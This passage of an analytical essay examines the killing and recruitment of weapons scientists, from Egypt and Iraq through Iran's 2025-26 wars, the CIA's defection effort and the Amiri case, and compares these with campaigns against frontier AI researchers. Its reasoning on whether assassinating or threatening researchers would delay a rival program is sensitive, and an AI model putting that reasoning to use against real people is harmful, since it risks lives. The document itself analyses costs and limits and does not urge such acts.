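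Natural deaths may also understate what a deliberate campaign could do. The averages cover everyone in a sample who died, whereas an attacker would try to pick the people whose loss would hurt most. A campaign could also frighten away recruits and make colleagues wonder whether they are next, which an inventor's heart attack doesn't do. But the attacker might well pick the wrong people, because even colleagues' publications and patents reveal only part of who helped whom.

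The German universities suffered lasting damage, but a foreign state would find it difficult to create the conditions that caused it. The universities lost many leading researchers at once, along with the teachers of the next generation, while their own government kept qualified successors out. A foreign state might persuade or frighten a group of senior researchers into leaving a lab, but it would have much less power to stop the lab from hiring from the thousands of AI graduates in the lab's own country.

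## Killings of weapons scientists and their effect on Iran's nuclear program

Unlike the natural deaths that researchers have studied, killings of weapons scientists have deliberately chosen victims and frighten the survivors. *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, Jordan and Whitlark's summary of their data for Georgia Tech, attributes the attacks since 1944 on people in nine countries' nuclear programs to at least four governments. The United States and Israel allegedly carried out the most, and Britain and the Soviet Union carried out others. The most frequent targets since 1950 have worked for Egypt, Iran and Iraq.

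Only some of the nearly 100 cases were deaths. Before the wars of 2025 and 2026, Whitlark gave a count of 48 killings in a talk at NDISC, a security research centre at the University of Notre Dame. She remarked that this is a small number if killing scientists works and a large one if it doesn't.

The totals cannot show whether killing scientists slows a weapons program, because governments tend to kill scientists when a program already alarms them, and they often use sabotage, sanctions or bombing at the same time. If the program then slows, the killings may have had little to do with it.

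### Egypt and Iraq

In the early 1960s Egypt hired German engineers to build missiles, some of whom had worked on the Nazi V-2 rocket. Tobey writes that Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, killed the head of a German company that helped Egypt buy what it needed, and tried to kill an electronics expert. It also reportedly sent threats to others. Most of the Germans went home over the next few years, and Egypt never worked out how to guide its rockets.

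The threats probably contributed, but West Germany was also pressing its citizens to leave and helping them find work at home. The program was unusually easy to disrupt because it relied on a small group of foreigners who had better options elsewhere.

Iraq also depended on foreigners. In June 1980 an unidentified attacker in Paris killed Yahia El-Meshad, the Egyptian who led Iraq's nuclear program. That year Mossad allegedly bombed the home of an Italian engineer and the offices of his company. Jordan and Whitlark describe the bombings as a warning to Europeans working for Iraq. Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's reactor a year later, so nobody can tell how much El-Meshad's death would have mattered by itself. Iraq then began a larger and more secret effort to enrich uranium, which had not produced a bomb by the start of the Gulf War in 1991.

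The giant gun that the Canadian engineer Gerald Bull was building for Iraq was the closest thing to a one-man program. The project ended after an unknown killer shot him in 1990. But British customs officers seized sections of the barrel within weeks, so even in this case the effect of the death can't be separated from the effect of the seizure.

### Iran from 2007 to 2020

Iran ran an organised effort to design a nuclear weapon, the Amad Plan, until 2003. The Institute for Science and International Security has studied records of the meetings at which the plan's leaders scaled it down. The leaders divided the work into a secret part and an open part that could pass for ordinary research. They also agreed to keep their staff and document everything they had done. SPND, a defence ministry organisation known by its Persian initials, later took over much of the work.

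Tobey lists four deaths among Iranian nuclear scientists and engineers between 2007 and 2011, although the first may have been an industrial accident. In January 2012, another attack killed an official from the Natanz enrichment plant. Iran blamed Israel, the United States and Britain, which all denied responsibility. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, a physicist who survived an attack in 2010, became head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization in 2011.

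Other sabotage makes the effect of these deaths hard to measure. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* reports that Stuxnet, a computer worm the United States and Israel developed together, wrecked about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium in the same period. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks the killings of 2025 did lasting damage, but it considers these earlier ones disruptive in the short term and manageable in the long term.

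In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the Amad Plan and founded SPND. He was probably the hardest person in Iran's weapons work to replace, yet the Washington Post reported at the time that his death would have little effect on the current nuclear program. *Israel killed at least 14 scientists* (2025), an Associated Press report published by Arab News, later quoted Lova Rinel, an analyst in Paris, who said the killing had delayed the program without ending it and was "more symbolic than strategic". It also quoted Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, who said every such setback had postponed the program "a little bit". They agree that the delay was short but disagree about whether it was worthwhile.

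Iran's parliament responded to the killing with a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20 per cent, use more advanced centrifuges and reduce international monitoring unless Iran got relief from sanctions. In *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, Agahi (2026) cites the law as evidence that the killing backfired. Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent, not far below the 90 per cent used in weapons.

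The killing was only one of the causes. The United States had abandoned the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's program two years earlier, and the law made its demands conditional on sanctions. But enrichment didn't depend on Fakhrizadeh, so Iran could speed it up regardless of how his death affected weapons design.

### The wars of 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed a group of leading Iranian weapons scientists in June 2025, at the start of a 12-day war. The United States joined the bombing. Unlike in earlier years, Israel immediately said it had killed the scientists and explained why. An Israeli commander told PBS Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026) that planners had started with roughly 100 scientists and chosen about a dozen they considered most valuable.

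The United States and Israel began a second war in late February 2026, and their first strikes killed SPND's chairman, Hossein Jabal Amelian. *Before winding down the war*, by the CNN journalists Salem and Shalev, reported that by April the killings had extended well beyond famous professors. The dead included Mohammad Reza Kia, a young nuclear scientist whose public record consisted of a few papers and a doctoral program. An Israeli security source told the journalists that the targets included laboratory staff, libraries, archives and "the ranks that could replace them". The war was still under way in early September, when Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026) reported that Iran was determined to continue it.

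Pavel Podvig, a nuclear weapons analyst in Geneva, had foreseen this widening in June 2025. In comments that Arab News published, he asked where such a campaign would stop, and whether Israel would start killing physics students. If successors can replace the leaders, an attacker who wants a lasting delay has to target the successors too. They are more numerous and harder to identify, and many have not yet done any weapons work.

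Published counts of the dead differ. The Institute for Science and International Security counts six killings before June 2025. Tobey's list gives the same total when the deaths of 2012 and 2020 are added. Jordan and Whitlark count ten since 2007. Uncertain cases probably explain part of the gap. For example, Iran accused Israel of poisoning two nuclear scientists within three days in 2022, but ABC News reports in *Hamas leader's assassination sheds light on a long history of alleged Israeli attacks* that the circumstances remain unclear.

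Israel's military named 11 scientists killed in June 2025, Zarka said at least 14 were killed, and the Institute for Science and International Security listed 19 by adding eight names from Iranian media. Not all of those eight worked on nuclear weapons, and Israel may not have targeted all of them. One was an antenna specialist, and another was married to a man on the Israeli list. A third, an AI researcher, died after an explosion in a building opposite his home. Another of the eight has almost the same name as one of the 11, so the total may count one man twice. Eleven is therefore the best figure for the people Israel has said it meant to kill.

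### Who the dead were

The Institute for Science and International Security profiled the 11 scientists and found that their average age was 60. Eight were born in 1966 or earlier and the other three in the 1970s. Nine had worked on the Amad Plan. All 11 had worked for SPND or had ties to it, and six had been senior managers there.

Most of the scientists killed knew about weapons design. Six were experts in explosives, four in the devices that start a nuclear chain reaction, and four in measuring how weapon components perform in tests. At least three could write or run computer simulations of nuclear weapons. Only two had studied the theory of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. According to Al Majalla, Israel concentrated on weapons design because Iran already knew how to enrich uranium but had not finished designing a weapon.

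The scientists' age makes their loss more serious in one respect, because the older scientists were nearly the only people who had worked on a complete weapon design as a team. Iran had not run a full weapons program since 2003, when most Iranians now under 45 were still students or schoolchildren. But several of the older scientists would soon have retired, and they had had more than 20 years to train successors.

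The scientists seem to have used the time to train successors. Ten of the 11 had held university posts, and Abbasi-Davani and the physicist Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi had each supervised many graduate theses. Law in Action's *How to Kill Scientists and Get Away with It* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Iran often pairs nuclear scientists with younger students on experiments. A student who has helped with a simulation still has much to learn before leading a weapons project, but Iran did not have to train replacements from scratch.

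Tobey argues that an attacker is likely to target the wrong people. The attacker has to predict whose skills the program will need to solve its next problem, and past achievements are a poor guide to that. Engineers may matter more than scientists once a program starts building things, and the technicians who run the machines may matter most.

His best example is the American plot against Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist. In 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, called Heisenberg's position in German physics "essentially unique". An American agent attended a lecture Heisenberg gave in Switzerland, with authority to kill him if he showed signs of being close to a bomb. He showed none, and the agent did not act. Germany was far from building a bomb, and scientists on the American project had overestimated Heisenberg's part in the German effort, even though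 several of them had studied with him.

Israel knew far more about Iran's program than the Allies knew about Germany's. It had stolen an archive of the Amad Plan in 2018 and had decades of other intelligence. But the archive mainly showed who had mattered 20 years earlier. An attacker relying on such records could easily overlook a 40-year-old engineer who had since become more important.

### How long the killings delayed Iran

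Officials on both sides made claims about the delay that suited them. Zarka told the Associated Press that the deaths in June 2025 had set the program back "quite a number of years", because the men had carried the knowledge in their heads. Mohammad Eslami, who runs Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, told PBS Frontline that the deaths had no effect and that the dead were just university lecturers.

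A statement from the president of Shahid Beheshti University is more believable than either. His university had employed five of the dead, and he said their loss had left a gap that would take time to fill, though Iran could fill it. He had good reason to play down the damage, so his admission suggests it was real.

The Institute for Science and International Security makes the most detailed argument for a long delay. Because Iran feared leaks, probably only a few people knew how the latest parts of the program fitted together. Israel killed many of those people and destroyed a copy of the program's archive, along with workshops and test facilities. Anyone who resumes the work will have fewer experienced colleagues and records to consult, and more to fear.

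This argument is stronger for the skill of managing the whole project, which nobody can learn from a journal article, than for the individual specialities. The program's leaders had ordered thorough documentation in 2003, and if one copy of an archive is destroyed, others may still exist. Arab News quotes Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat who worked on nuclear proliferation, as saying that Iran had substitutes "in maybe the next league down". He said they were less well qualified but would eventually finish the job.

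Two published estimates give a rough upper limit. *Killing the 'brain trust'* (Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues, 2026) reports a CIA assessment from before the June 2025 war that Iran could produce a crude nuclear device in about six months from the enriched uranium it already had. In April 2026 Nicole Grajewski, who studies Iran's program at Sciences Po in Paris, told Salem and Shalev that Iran could in theory rush to build a weapon within one to two years if the war stopped.

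The difference is six to 18 months. It reflects everything that had happened to the program by then, including two rounds of bombing, so the killings can account for only part of it. The comparison is crude because the two estimates come from different analysts, who may have had different weapons in mind. Grajewski also spoke before any killings that came later in the war.

Because of the damage to Iran's uranium supply, the scientists' deaths may not delay a bomb. A bomb needs both fissile material and a working design, and Iran can work on both at the same time, so the slower task determines when the bomb is ready. Suppose Iran needs 18 months to dig out its uranium, enrich it further and turn it into metal. If the deaths extend the remaining design work from six months to 12, they do not delay the bomb. If Iran instead has a secret supply ready for use, the same deaths delay the bomb by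 six months.

Podvig regards the nuclear material as the "key element" because the rest is reasonably well known once a state has that material. As of March 2026, PBS Frontline and its partners had found no sign that Iran had retrieved its enriched uranium from the rubble or rebuilt the plant that converts it to metal. This evidence suggests that a lack of usable material was holding Iran back at least as much as a shortage of weapons designers.

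Later assessments also give more weight to damaged equipment than to lost people. In July, Ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program disappear* (2026) quoted former senior Israeli officials who thought Iran still had the expertise to rebuild. In August, Jakes's *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program. Here's Where That Stands* (2026) cited officials and experts who said the war might have slowed the program but had not stopped it. Inspectors believed Iran still had enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs.

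The most recent estimate comes from Ephraim Asculai, who worked at the Israel Atomic Energy Commission for more than 40 years. In an interview for *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026), published in November, he said Iran had "all the personnel required and all the knowledge". He doubted that the military damage would delay the program by more than another two or three years. He said this after two rounds of killings, and an Israeli expert has little reason to understate the effect of his own country's campaign. But he also pointed out that inspectors could visit only the Bushehr power reactor, so his view of the workforce is a judgement rather than a measurement.

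The evidence is consistent with the killings of June 2025 delaying the program by months, or possibly not at all while Iran lacks usable uranium. The deaths alone would cause a delay of several years only if nearly all the important knowledge was lost with the scientists, which seems unlikely after two decades of teaching and record-keeping. The estimates are weaker for the 2026 killings because less is known about who died and what work they did.

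### Ability and political choice

A state that has not decided to build a bomb may take years to get one, however good its scientists are. According to Mekhennet and colleagues, neither the CIA nor Mossad believed that Iran had started building a weapon before the June 2025 war. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, had forbidden nuclear weapons in a religious ruling in 2003, but SPND's researchers were looking for ways to build a bomb faster in case he changed his mind.

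This makes Zarka's other argument hard to assess. He said Iran would have had a bomb long ago without the repeated setbacks to its program, some of which Iran blamed on Israeli sabotage. That may be true, but Khamenei's ruling would also explain why no bomb appeared. Someone who credits the killings with all the years without a bomb since 2007 has to assume that Iran was trying to finish one throughout.

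Iran had tried to gain influence by staying close to having a nuclear weapon without building one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability (2026)* attributes the failure of this strategy to the risk that threatening to build a weapon would provoke the attack Iran wanted to prevent. Israel and the United States did attack. A government that has learned this lesson might give up its nuclear ambitions or conclude that only a finished weapon would protect it.

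Strikes at the start of the 2026 war killed Khamenei, who had imposed the ban, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. The war also killed scientists who could have helped to break the ban. Some of PBS Frontline's sources feared that the government, if it survived, would rush to build a bomb as a deterrent. In June, Western officials judged the risk of a secret Iranian bomb to be higher than before the first strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *Western Analysts*.

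The killings and the bombing happened together, and both probably affected Iran's decision about whether to build a weapon. If Iran builds one partly in response, it could have it sooner than if nobody had attacked, even with a less experienced team.

### Threats to the survivors

In June 2025, Israel threatened surviving scientists on social media and offered rewards to informants. The Institute for Science and International Security expects the threats and rewards to reinforce each other. A scientist who joins a secret project now has to worry about being killed and about colleagues reporting the project to Israel. Team members who cannot trust one another will share less, and the work will slow even if nobody resigns.

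Al Majalla reports that Iran moved surviving scientists and their families into guarded homes and replaced the scientists who taught at universities. These measures protect the weapons program but make it somewhat harder to sustain, because the people best able to train the next generation no longer meet students.

Evidence that the threats have kept people away from weapons work is much harder to find. Zarka predicted only that future recruits would "think twice". Vacancies and resignations in a secret program aren't made public, and scientists who avoid weapons work have good reason not to say so. A Washington Post reporter also told PBS Frontline that Iran has spent a decade or more encouraging students to take up theoretical physics and nuclear subjects. Iran can therefore lose many potential recruits and still find enough.

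Iranian scientists also fear their own government. Hecker and Milani point out in *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists* that it has intimidated scientists and imprisoned some. A scientist whom SPND wants to recruit may therefore face danger whether he accepts or refuses. Threats are more likely to work on people who have a safe way out. The German engineers in Egypt had one, and the CIA has tried to offer one to some Iranians.

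### What the killings cost

Most of the known victims of the June 2025 killings were not scientists. Mekhennet and colleagues, working with the investigative group Bellingcat, verified 71 civilian casualties in five of the strikes. One strike on an apartment building killed ten civilians, including a two-month-old baby. Another missed its target, Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, and killed his 17-year-old son. Israel killed the father 11 days later at a relative's house, in a strike that killed 15 civilians, including four children.

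Iraj Rasooli, a microbiologist who lived three floors below Tehranchi, lost his daughter, son-in-law and grandson. He told PBS Frontline that he had known his neighbour as a physicist and university chancellor, and that Israel perhaps knew more about him. Israeli officials said they had done everything possible to limit civilian deaths.

Foreign governments also lost information about Iran's program, as Tobey had predicted in 2012. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) need to know who does what and to interview those people, and a government whose scientists are being murdered has a reason, or an excuse, to refuse. Abbasi-Davani had already complained in 2011 that his colleagues' names and addresses appeared in documents connected with international sanctions. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Four ways the killing of Iran's nuclear scientist will undercut US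 national security* (2020) notes that Iran later turned down IAEA requests to meet Fakhrizadeh, saying that an interview could lead to his assassination.

The bombing in June 2025 led to a larger loss of oversight. The IAEA eventually withdrew its inspectors from Iran because the attacks had made their work unsafe, and Iran has since kept them out of the sites that Israel and the United States attacked. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, told PBS Frontline in March 2026 that it had lost the continuous knowledge it needed to confirm that Iran's program was peaceful. Meanwhile, satellite images showed Iran enlarging a deep underground site known as Pickaxe Mountain, which inspectors have never entered. By September, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) was reporting new alarm about the site. A one-year delay is less useful to attackers if they can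 no longer tell when the program has recovered.

It is less clear whether the killings hardened Iranians' resolve. Thousands attended the scientists' funerals, and an imam in Tehran said the bombing had brought the country together. The government chose the imam and supervised the reporters who heard him, so his statement shows what the government wanted people to believe. A few months later, the government killed thousands of Iranians while putting down protests. The 2020 law is better evidence of a political reaction because it changed what the program did.

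Killing scientists can also cause expertise to move across borders. Al Majalla reports that scientists connected with SPND secretly visited Russian military research institutes at least twice in 2024, and argues that Iran has more reason to seek help from Russia or North Korea after losing its own experts. WHMI's *Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm uranium expertise reaching black market* raises the concern that Iran could lose control of people and material if its government weakened, though an expert it quotes considered the risk of a black market low for now.

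The United States took the opposite approach when the Soviet Union collapsed and left thousands of weapons scientists short of money. As Agahi describes, it paid for civilian research and helped set up a centre in 1992 that gave them peaceful work, so they would have less reason to sell what they knew. This approach required the scientists' governments to cooperate, which Israel could not expect from Iran.

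### How an AI program would differ

A frontier lab should recover more easily than Iran's weapons program from losing its leaders. Most of Iran's experience belonged to men of about 60 who had last worked on a complete design in 2003. AI researchers build new models every year, and their successors work on those models with them. Those successors would therefore have recent experience of the whole process, which younger Iranians lacked.

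The estimated delay of only a few months makes killing scientists look ineffective against a nuclear program, but a delay that short could matter more in a close race between two AI labs. A bomb would give Iran much the same protection in 2029 as in 2027, whereas an AI program that loses four months to a rival may lose its lead, and the rival could use the time to get further ahead.

The supply of chips could limit the pace of an AI program, as uranium limits Iran's nuclear program. A lab waiting for a data centre can meanwhile replace the people it has lost, and may still finish its next model on schedule.

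Threats might drive away more AI researchers than Iranian weapons scientists, because AI researchers can usually find well-paid work elsewhere. But their government could guard the most important ones and keep their work secret, as Iran did. Rivals now learn a good deal about each other's progress from published papers, released models and staff who change jobs. A state that attacked the other side's researchers would lose much of that information. If it had its own frontier labs, it would also expose their staff to retaliation in kind.

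## Persuading Iranian nuclear scientists to defect

A state can also remove scientists from a rival's program by persuading them to leave. In 2005 the CIA began a secret effort, which its officials called the Brain Drain, to persuade Iranian nuclear scientists to defect. The Los Angeles Times revealed the program in December 2007 in *CIA has recruited Iranians to defect*.

The CIA had encouraged foreign scientists and officers to defect since the height of the Cold War, generally for their information. The Brain Drain was also meant to leave Iran short of skilled people. A former official said the agency listed dozens of candidates by asking whose removal would do most to slow or stop Iran's nuclear program. Trying to create a shortage made sense only if Iran had few people with the necessary skills.

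The White House wanted the CIA to spread the word among Iranians that the United States would help officials leave. The CIA preferred to approach a few people, because it assumed that Iran was watching its key staff and might send false defectors.

Iranian scientists were hard to approach at home, so the CIA staged academic conferences abroad. A former intelligence officer told the journalist Golden, who describes the conferences in the book *Spy Schools*, that a businessman would sponsor each one with $500,000 to $2 million of the agency's money. A genuine scientific institute would host it without knowing who was paying. The topic would be a civilian branch of nuclear physics that matched the interests of one Iranian scientist. Iran sometimes let its scientists attend such events under guard, and a CIA officer would try to speak to the targeted scientist alone and offer to take him to the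 United States.

The offer included help for the scientist's wife and children, long-term financial support and the cost of the children's education. The Yeshiva World reports that a 1949 law lets the CIA bring up to 100 people a year into the United States outside the usual immigration rules. Payments to defectors often continue for 20 years or more, according to NBC Bay Area. Bob Baer, a former CIA officer, told the station that defectors seldom settle well despite this support.

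One engineer who had assembled centrifuges agreed to defect only if he could study for a doctorate at MIT. The CIA had brought him out of Iran without his diplomas, so a group of professors examined him in person instead. MIT administrators told Golden they knew nothing about it, but two academics confirmed important parts of the story.

### How many people defected

By late 2007 the defection program had produced a "handful" of significant defections, according to the Los Angeles Times. Officials put the number of well-placed defectors at fewer than six. They came from the middle and upper ranks of Iran's nuclear program, but none was essential to it or could describe all of it. The former official conceded that Iran had replacements but insisted that "we did slow the program". Golden's source also said the defections had hindered Iran, but neither source said by how much.

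In a short *New Republic* piece, *What Did The Iranian Defectors Say?*, Chotiner asked how defections after 2005 could have slowed a weapons program that Iran had halted in 2003. The likeliest answer is that Iran kept enriching uranium after it stopped designing weapons. Losing people who could build centrifuges would have slowed enrichment, but the delay would have been noticeable only if Iran had nobody else to do their jobs.

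In 2026 the reporter David Kirkpatrick described a much more successful effort in *The New Yorker*. His main source was Kevin Chalker, a former CIA officer who had approached many Iranian scientists, three-quarters of whom eventually agreed to cooperate. SpyTalk's *An Astounding Tale of CIA Ops Against Iran*, a commentary on the article, quotes Kirkpatrick's summary of Chalker's offer as "defect or die". The scientists knew that Israel was killing their peers, and one of Chalker's colleagues saw the offer as a lifeline. Chalker was confident that the people who turned him down were later killed, but he couldn't name any scientist killed by Americans.

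The Los Angeles Times counted people who had left Iran within two years, while the other report's count of people who "agreed to cooperate" may include informants who stayed in their jobs. The CIA also chose whom to approach, so the three-quarters figure doesn't show what share of all Iranian scientists would have accepted.

Chalker's own claims suggest a limit on how many people he approached. Five people in Iran's nuclear program died in known or suspected attacks between 2007 and early 2012. If everyone who refused Chalker was among those five, he had at most five refusals, which would mean he approached at most 20 people and persuaded at most 15. The true figures could be lower, since some of the five may never have received an offer, or higher if he was wrong about what happened to those who refused.

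Fear of being killed can't explain the earliest defections. When the Los Angeles Times published its report, only one of those five scientists had died, possibly in an accident, and the next wasn't killed until January 2010. Money, discontent with the government and the chance to study abroad probably mattered more at first.

All these accounts come from people with an interest in the program's reputation. The Los Angeles Times and Golden relied on intelligence officials, mostly unnamed, who could claim success without anyone being able to check it. The officials' admission that no defector was essential is more believable because it made the program look less impressive.

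Chalker spoke under his own name but had more to gain. He wanted to repair his reputation after a lawsuit and critical reporting about his later work involving Qatar, and in SpyTalk's view he also hoped for new clients. He told Kirkpatrick that his work had "prevented Iran from getting a nuke". SpyTalk considers the core of his story well corroborated but says Kirkpatrick exposed some exaggerations. Other sources confirm that Chalker recruited scientists, but they can't confirm what Iran would have achieved if those scientists had stayed.

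Press speculation in 2007 also linked the CIA to Ali Reza Asgari, a former Iranian deputy defence minister who disappeared that February while visiting Turkey. Iran's police chief said Western agents had probably kidnapped him. Asgari knew a lot about Iran's conventional weapons and its ties to the Lebanese group Hezbollah, but he apparently had no part in the nuclear program. The CIA firmly denied involvement, so his disappearance is poor evidence about the Brain Drain.

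### Shahram Amiri

Much more is known about Shahram Amiri, because he went back to Iran. He specialised in measuring radioactive materials at Malek Ashtar University, which has links to Iran's defence ministry. *The Saga of Shahram Amiri* (HaghighatNejad, 2016) reconstructs his story from Iranian and foreign reports. Amiri flew to Saudi Arabia on a pilgrimage on 31 May 2009 and disappeared from Medina three days later. Iran accused Saudi Arabia of abducting him with American help, which the Saudis denied.

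Amiri lived in Arizona and later in Virginia. On 7 June 2010 Iranian television broadcast a video in which he said he had been kidnapped and tortured. In a second video, posted online the same night, he said he was free and had come to study, but missed home. In a third, released by the end of the month, he said that he had escaped from American agents and that the second video was a lie. In July he went to the Pakistani embassy in Washington, which housed Iran's diplomatic office, and asked to go home.

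Shahram Amiri landed in Tehran on 15 July 2010 to a hero's welcome. He called himself "a simple researcher" and said the CIA had offered him $50 million to stay, according to WBUR's *'Abducted' Nuclear Scientist Returns To Iran* (2010).

American officials gave a very different account in a New York Times report carried by the Taipei Times (2010). They said Amiri had been an informant inside Iran for several years before he defected, and had told the CIA how his university became the secret headquarters of Iran's nuclear work. They also named him as a source for the 2007 American intelligence assessment that concluded Iran had stopped its weapons work. The Daily Beast's *CIA*, summarising a Washington Post report, adds that the agency moved him because it suspected Iran had found him out. The CIA had promised him about $5 million, but sanctions prevented him from taking the money home.

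A week after his return, Iranian officials changed their story and began to present Amiri as a double agent who had fed the CIA false information. An American official quoted in Deccan Herald's *Iran now says scientist was double agent* (2010) called this "a joke". An Iranian website suggested that the CIA had abducted the wrong Shahram Amiri.

The evidence favours the view that Shahram Amiri defected voluntarily. Sadjadpour (2010), in *Curious Case of Missing Iranian Scientist*, pointed out that a prisoner could hardly have posted videos online. American diplomats' emails from 2010, which the State Department released five years later, also suggest that he chose to defect. One email, quoted in the Christian Science Monitor's *Why did Iran put nuclear scientist Shahram Amiri to death?*, reads "our friend has to be given a way out". Another described someone, apparently Amiri, as unhappy at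 how long his departure was taking. Iran also executed Amiri, which it would have had little reason to do if he had been a double agent who had served it well.

The value of Amiri's information is less certain. One American official told NBC that the CIA didn't pay $5 million "for nothing", but officials had reason to publicise the payment because it undermined the story that he had been kidnapped. Even these officials did not believe he had been central to weapons design. A former CIA official quoted by HaghighatNejad said Amiri provided "almost no information" beyond gossip from other scientists. A British newspaper reported that he had briefed international inspectors before they visited Iran's hidden enrichment plant at Fordow, but the man it described spoke good English, whereas Amiri said he had needed an interpreter.

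Amiri probably returned because his wife and young son had stayed in Iran. He said publicly that they had faced no problems, but by then he was in Tehran with his son on his lap. In 2014 a relative said the authorities "had taken all of us hostage" in the month before he came back. HaghighatNejad suggests that Iran wanted him home partly because news of the $5 million might tempt others to leave.

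The authorities arrested Amiri soon after the celebrations. In June 2012 Iran announced that a military court had sentenced him to ten years in prison and five years of internal exile. His wife saw him at another hearing in 2014, when he couldn't walk without help. In *Mother of Executed Iranian Scientist Describes Last Visit With Son*, published by the International Campaign for Human Rights in Iran, his mother said she had kept quiet because she believed her silence would help free him. Iran hanged him on 3 August 2016, the day after her last visit.

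A judiciary spokesman then said Amiri had given the United States vital information, as Fortune's *Iran Executes Nuclear Scientist for Spying for U.S* (2016) reported. The government had spent years denying that he knew anything important. It never explained why a ten-year sentence had become a death sentence.

### What the defectors' information was used for

A defector whose departure hardly slows a program may still help others sabotage, inspect or bomb it. Iranian defectors may have contributed to the Stuxnet cyberattack, the 2015 nuclear agreement and the strikes of June 2025, but the evidence for each differs greatly.

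The evidence that recruiting insiders slowed Iran's program is strongest for the Stuxnet cyberattack. An article published by the Belfer Center at Harvard says the United States and Israel had clearly "turned some scientists and other workers", who helped to get the code into Iran's nuclear facilities. It estimates that the attack slowed the program by only about a year. These insiders were useful because they still had access to the facilities, which a scientist who had defected to the United States would have lost. A defector could have described the equipment beforehand, but that would have helped less.

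Any effect on the 2015 agreement was less direct. Amiri may have helped persuade American intelligence agencies that Iran had stopped its weapons work, a conclusion that made negotiation easier to defend. But the Los Angeles Times reported that the agencies changed their minds mainly because of intercepted conversations and a journal with notes on the decision to stop. Sabotage may have made Iran more willing to negotiate, but the Belfer Center article acknowledges that Iran might have given up the program anyway.

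The link to the 2025 strikes is even weaker. Scientists who left between 2005 and 2010 knew the program as it was at least 15 years before the war. Israel had newer sources, including the weapons archive it stole in 2018. Early defectors might have helped analysts understand that archive, or identified students who later became important, but Israel could not have located anyone in 2025 from their knowledge alone.

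### Defection compared with killing

Defection and killing both deprive a program of a person's future work, but the person has to agree to defect. The CIA started with a list of the people whose loss would hurt Iran's program most, but those who defected were replaceable. The most important scientists were probably the best guarded, and perhaps also the best rewarded and most committed. An attacker can kill someone who would never agree to leave, as happened with Mohsen Fakhrizadeh.

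In the earlier example, losing six average researchers instead of the ten stars would delay the program by about three days. So the Brain Drain's few defections could have slowed Iran, as the former official claimed, without changing when it could build a bomb.

Defection produces far more information than assassination, because a defector can answer questions. The killings left more than 400 kilograms of Iran's enriched uranium unaccounted for, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We'll Go No More Enriching*. An informant might know where it is. An informant who stays in the program can keep reporting on it, but also keeps working for it.

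Suspicion of defectors can slow a program too. After someone leaves, officials have to assume that the rival knows whatever that person knew, and they may move work, restrict access or investigate loyal staff. Iran announced in 2011 that it had broken up a ring of 30 American spies and later arrested another 12, according to the United States Institute of Peace. The American government never verified the later arrests. Some of those detained may have been innocent, in which case Iran was harming its own workforce.

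A defector can change their mind, as Amiri did. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran nuclear defector* compared him at the time to Vitaly Yurchenko, a Soviet defector who had also gone home. But Iran didn't recover much of Amiri's work, because it sent him to prison. Washington lost more, because his return might discourage other defectors, as officials there admitted. Being able to undo a defection matters most when an intelligence service chooses the wrong person, because recruiting that person wastes money, while assassinating them kills someone who posed no threat.

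Killing scientists and persuading them to defect both endanger their families. Israel's strikes in 2025 killed scientists' relatives and neighbours, while Iran's government may detain or pressure the relatives of a defector. The CIA tried to reduce this risk by bringing out wives and children, but it can't easily move parents and siblings as well, and a large family trying to leave would attract attention.

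American law allows the CIA to resettle defectors but forbids it to assassinate people. A defector usually commits a serious crime in their home country, and Iran can punish spying with death. The threat behind Chalker's offers makes that distinction between resettlement and assassination less clear. According to SpyTalk's account of the *New Yorker* article, the CIA passed names to Israel and took little interest in what happened next. A scientist who defects because refusing could mean death has not made a free choice, and the CIA could share responsibility if its information led to a killing.

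### Paying Soviet scientists to do civilian work

American payments to former Soviet weapons scientists worked against a brain drain by giving them a reason to stay at home instead of selling their skills abroad. PONARS Eurasia's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue* describes how pay in Russian science had plummeted and few young people were entering it.

One of the main American programs, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, began in 1994. It paired scientists at former Soviet institutes with American national laboratories and companies, in the hope that the scientists would eventually find lasting private-sector jobs. By late 2007 it had started or completed 929 projects at about 200 facilities, according to Bellona (2008). The Department of Energy, which ran it, claimed to have engaged nearly 17,000 scientists.

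Congress's auditors at GAO found this figure misleading. They examined 97 projects involving about 6,450 scientists and found that more than half of the scientists had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. The department had also overstated how many private-sector jobs the program created. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) recommended that the department reassess whether it still needed the program. According to Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008), the department accepted the need for better records but rejected the call to reconsider the whole program.

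The American payments were meant to keep weapons skills from spreading, but they also helped weapons institutes stay open. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian weapons institutes told the auditors that the program helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*.

*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* gives better evidence than counts of scientists and jobs, which don't show whether the payments kept anyone from working for Iran. Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists for the paper, and about 20 per cent said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, while Russian grants made no such difference.

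This suggests that contact with Western colleagues, or hope of future support from them, mattered in addition to the money. The survey measured only what people said they would consider, and perhaps few of that 20 per cent were ever ready to move to North Korea. Western programs may also have chosen scientists who already preferred to work with the West. The survey is still firmer evidence than any available for the Brain Drain, because it compares people who received help with people who did not.

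### What would be different for AI researchers

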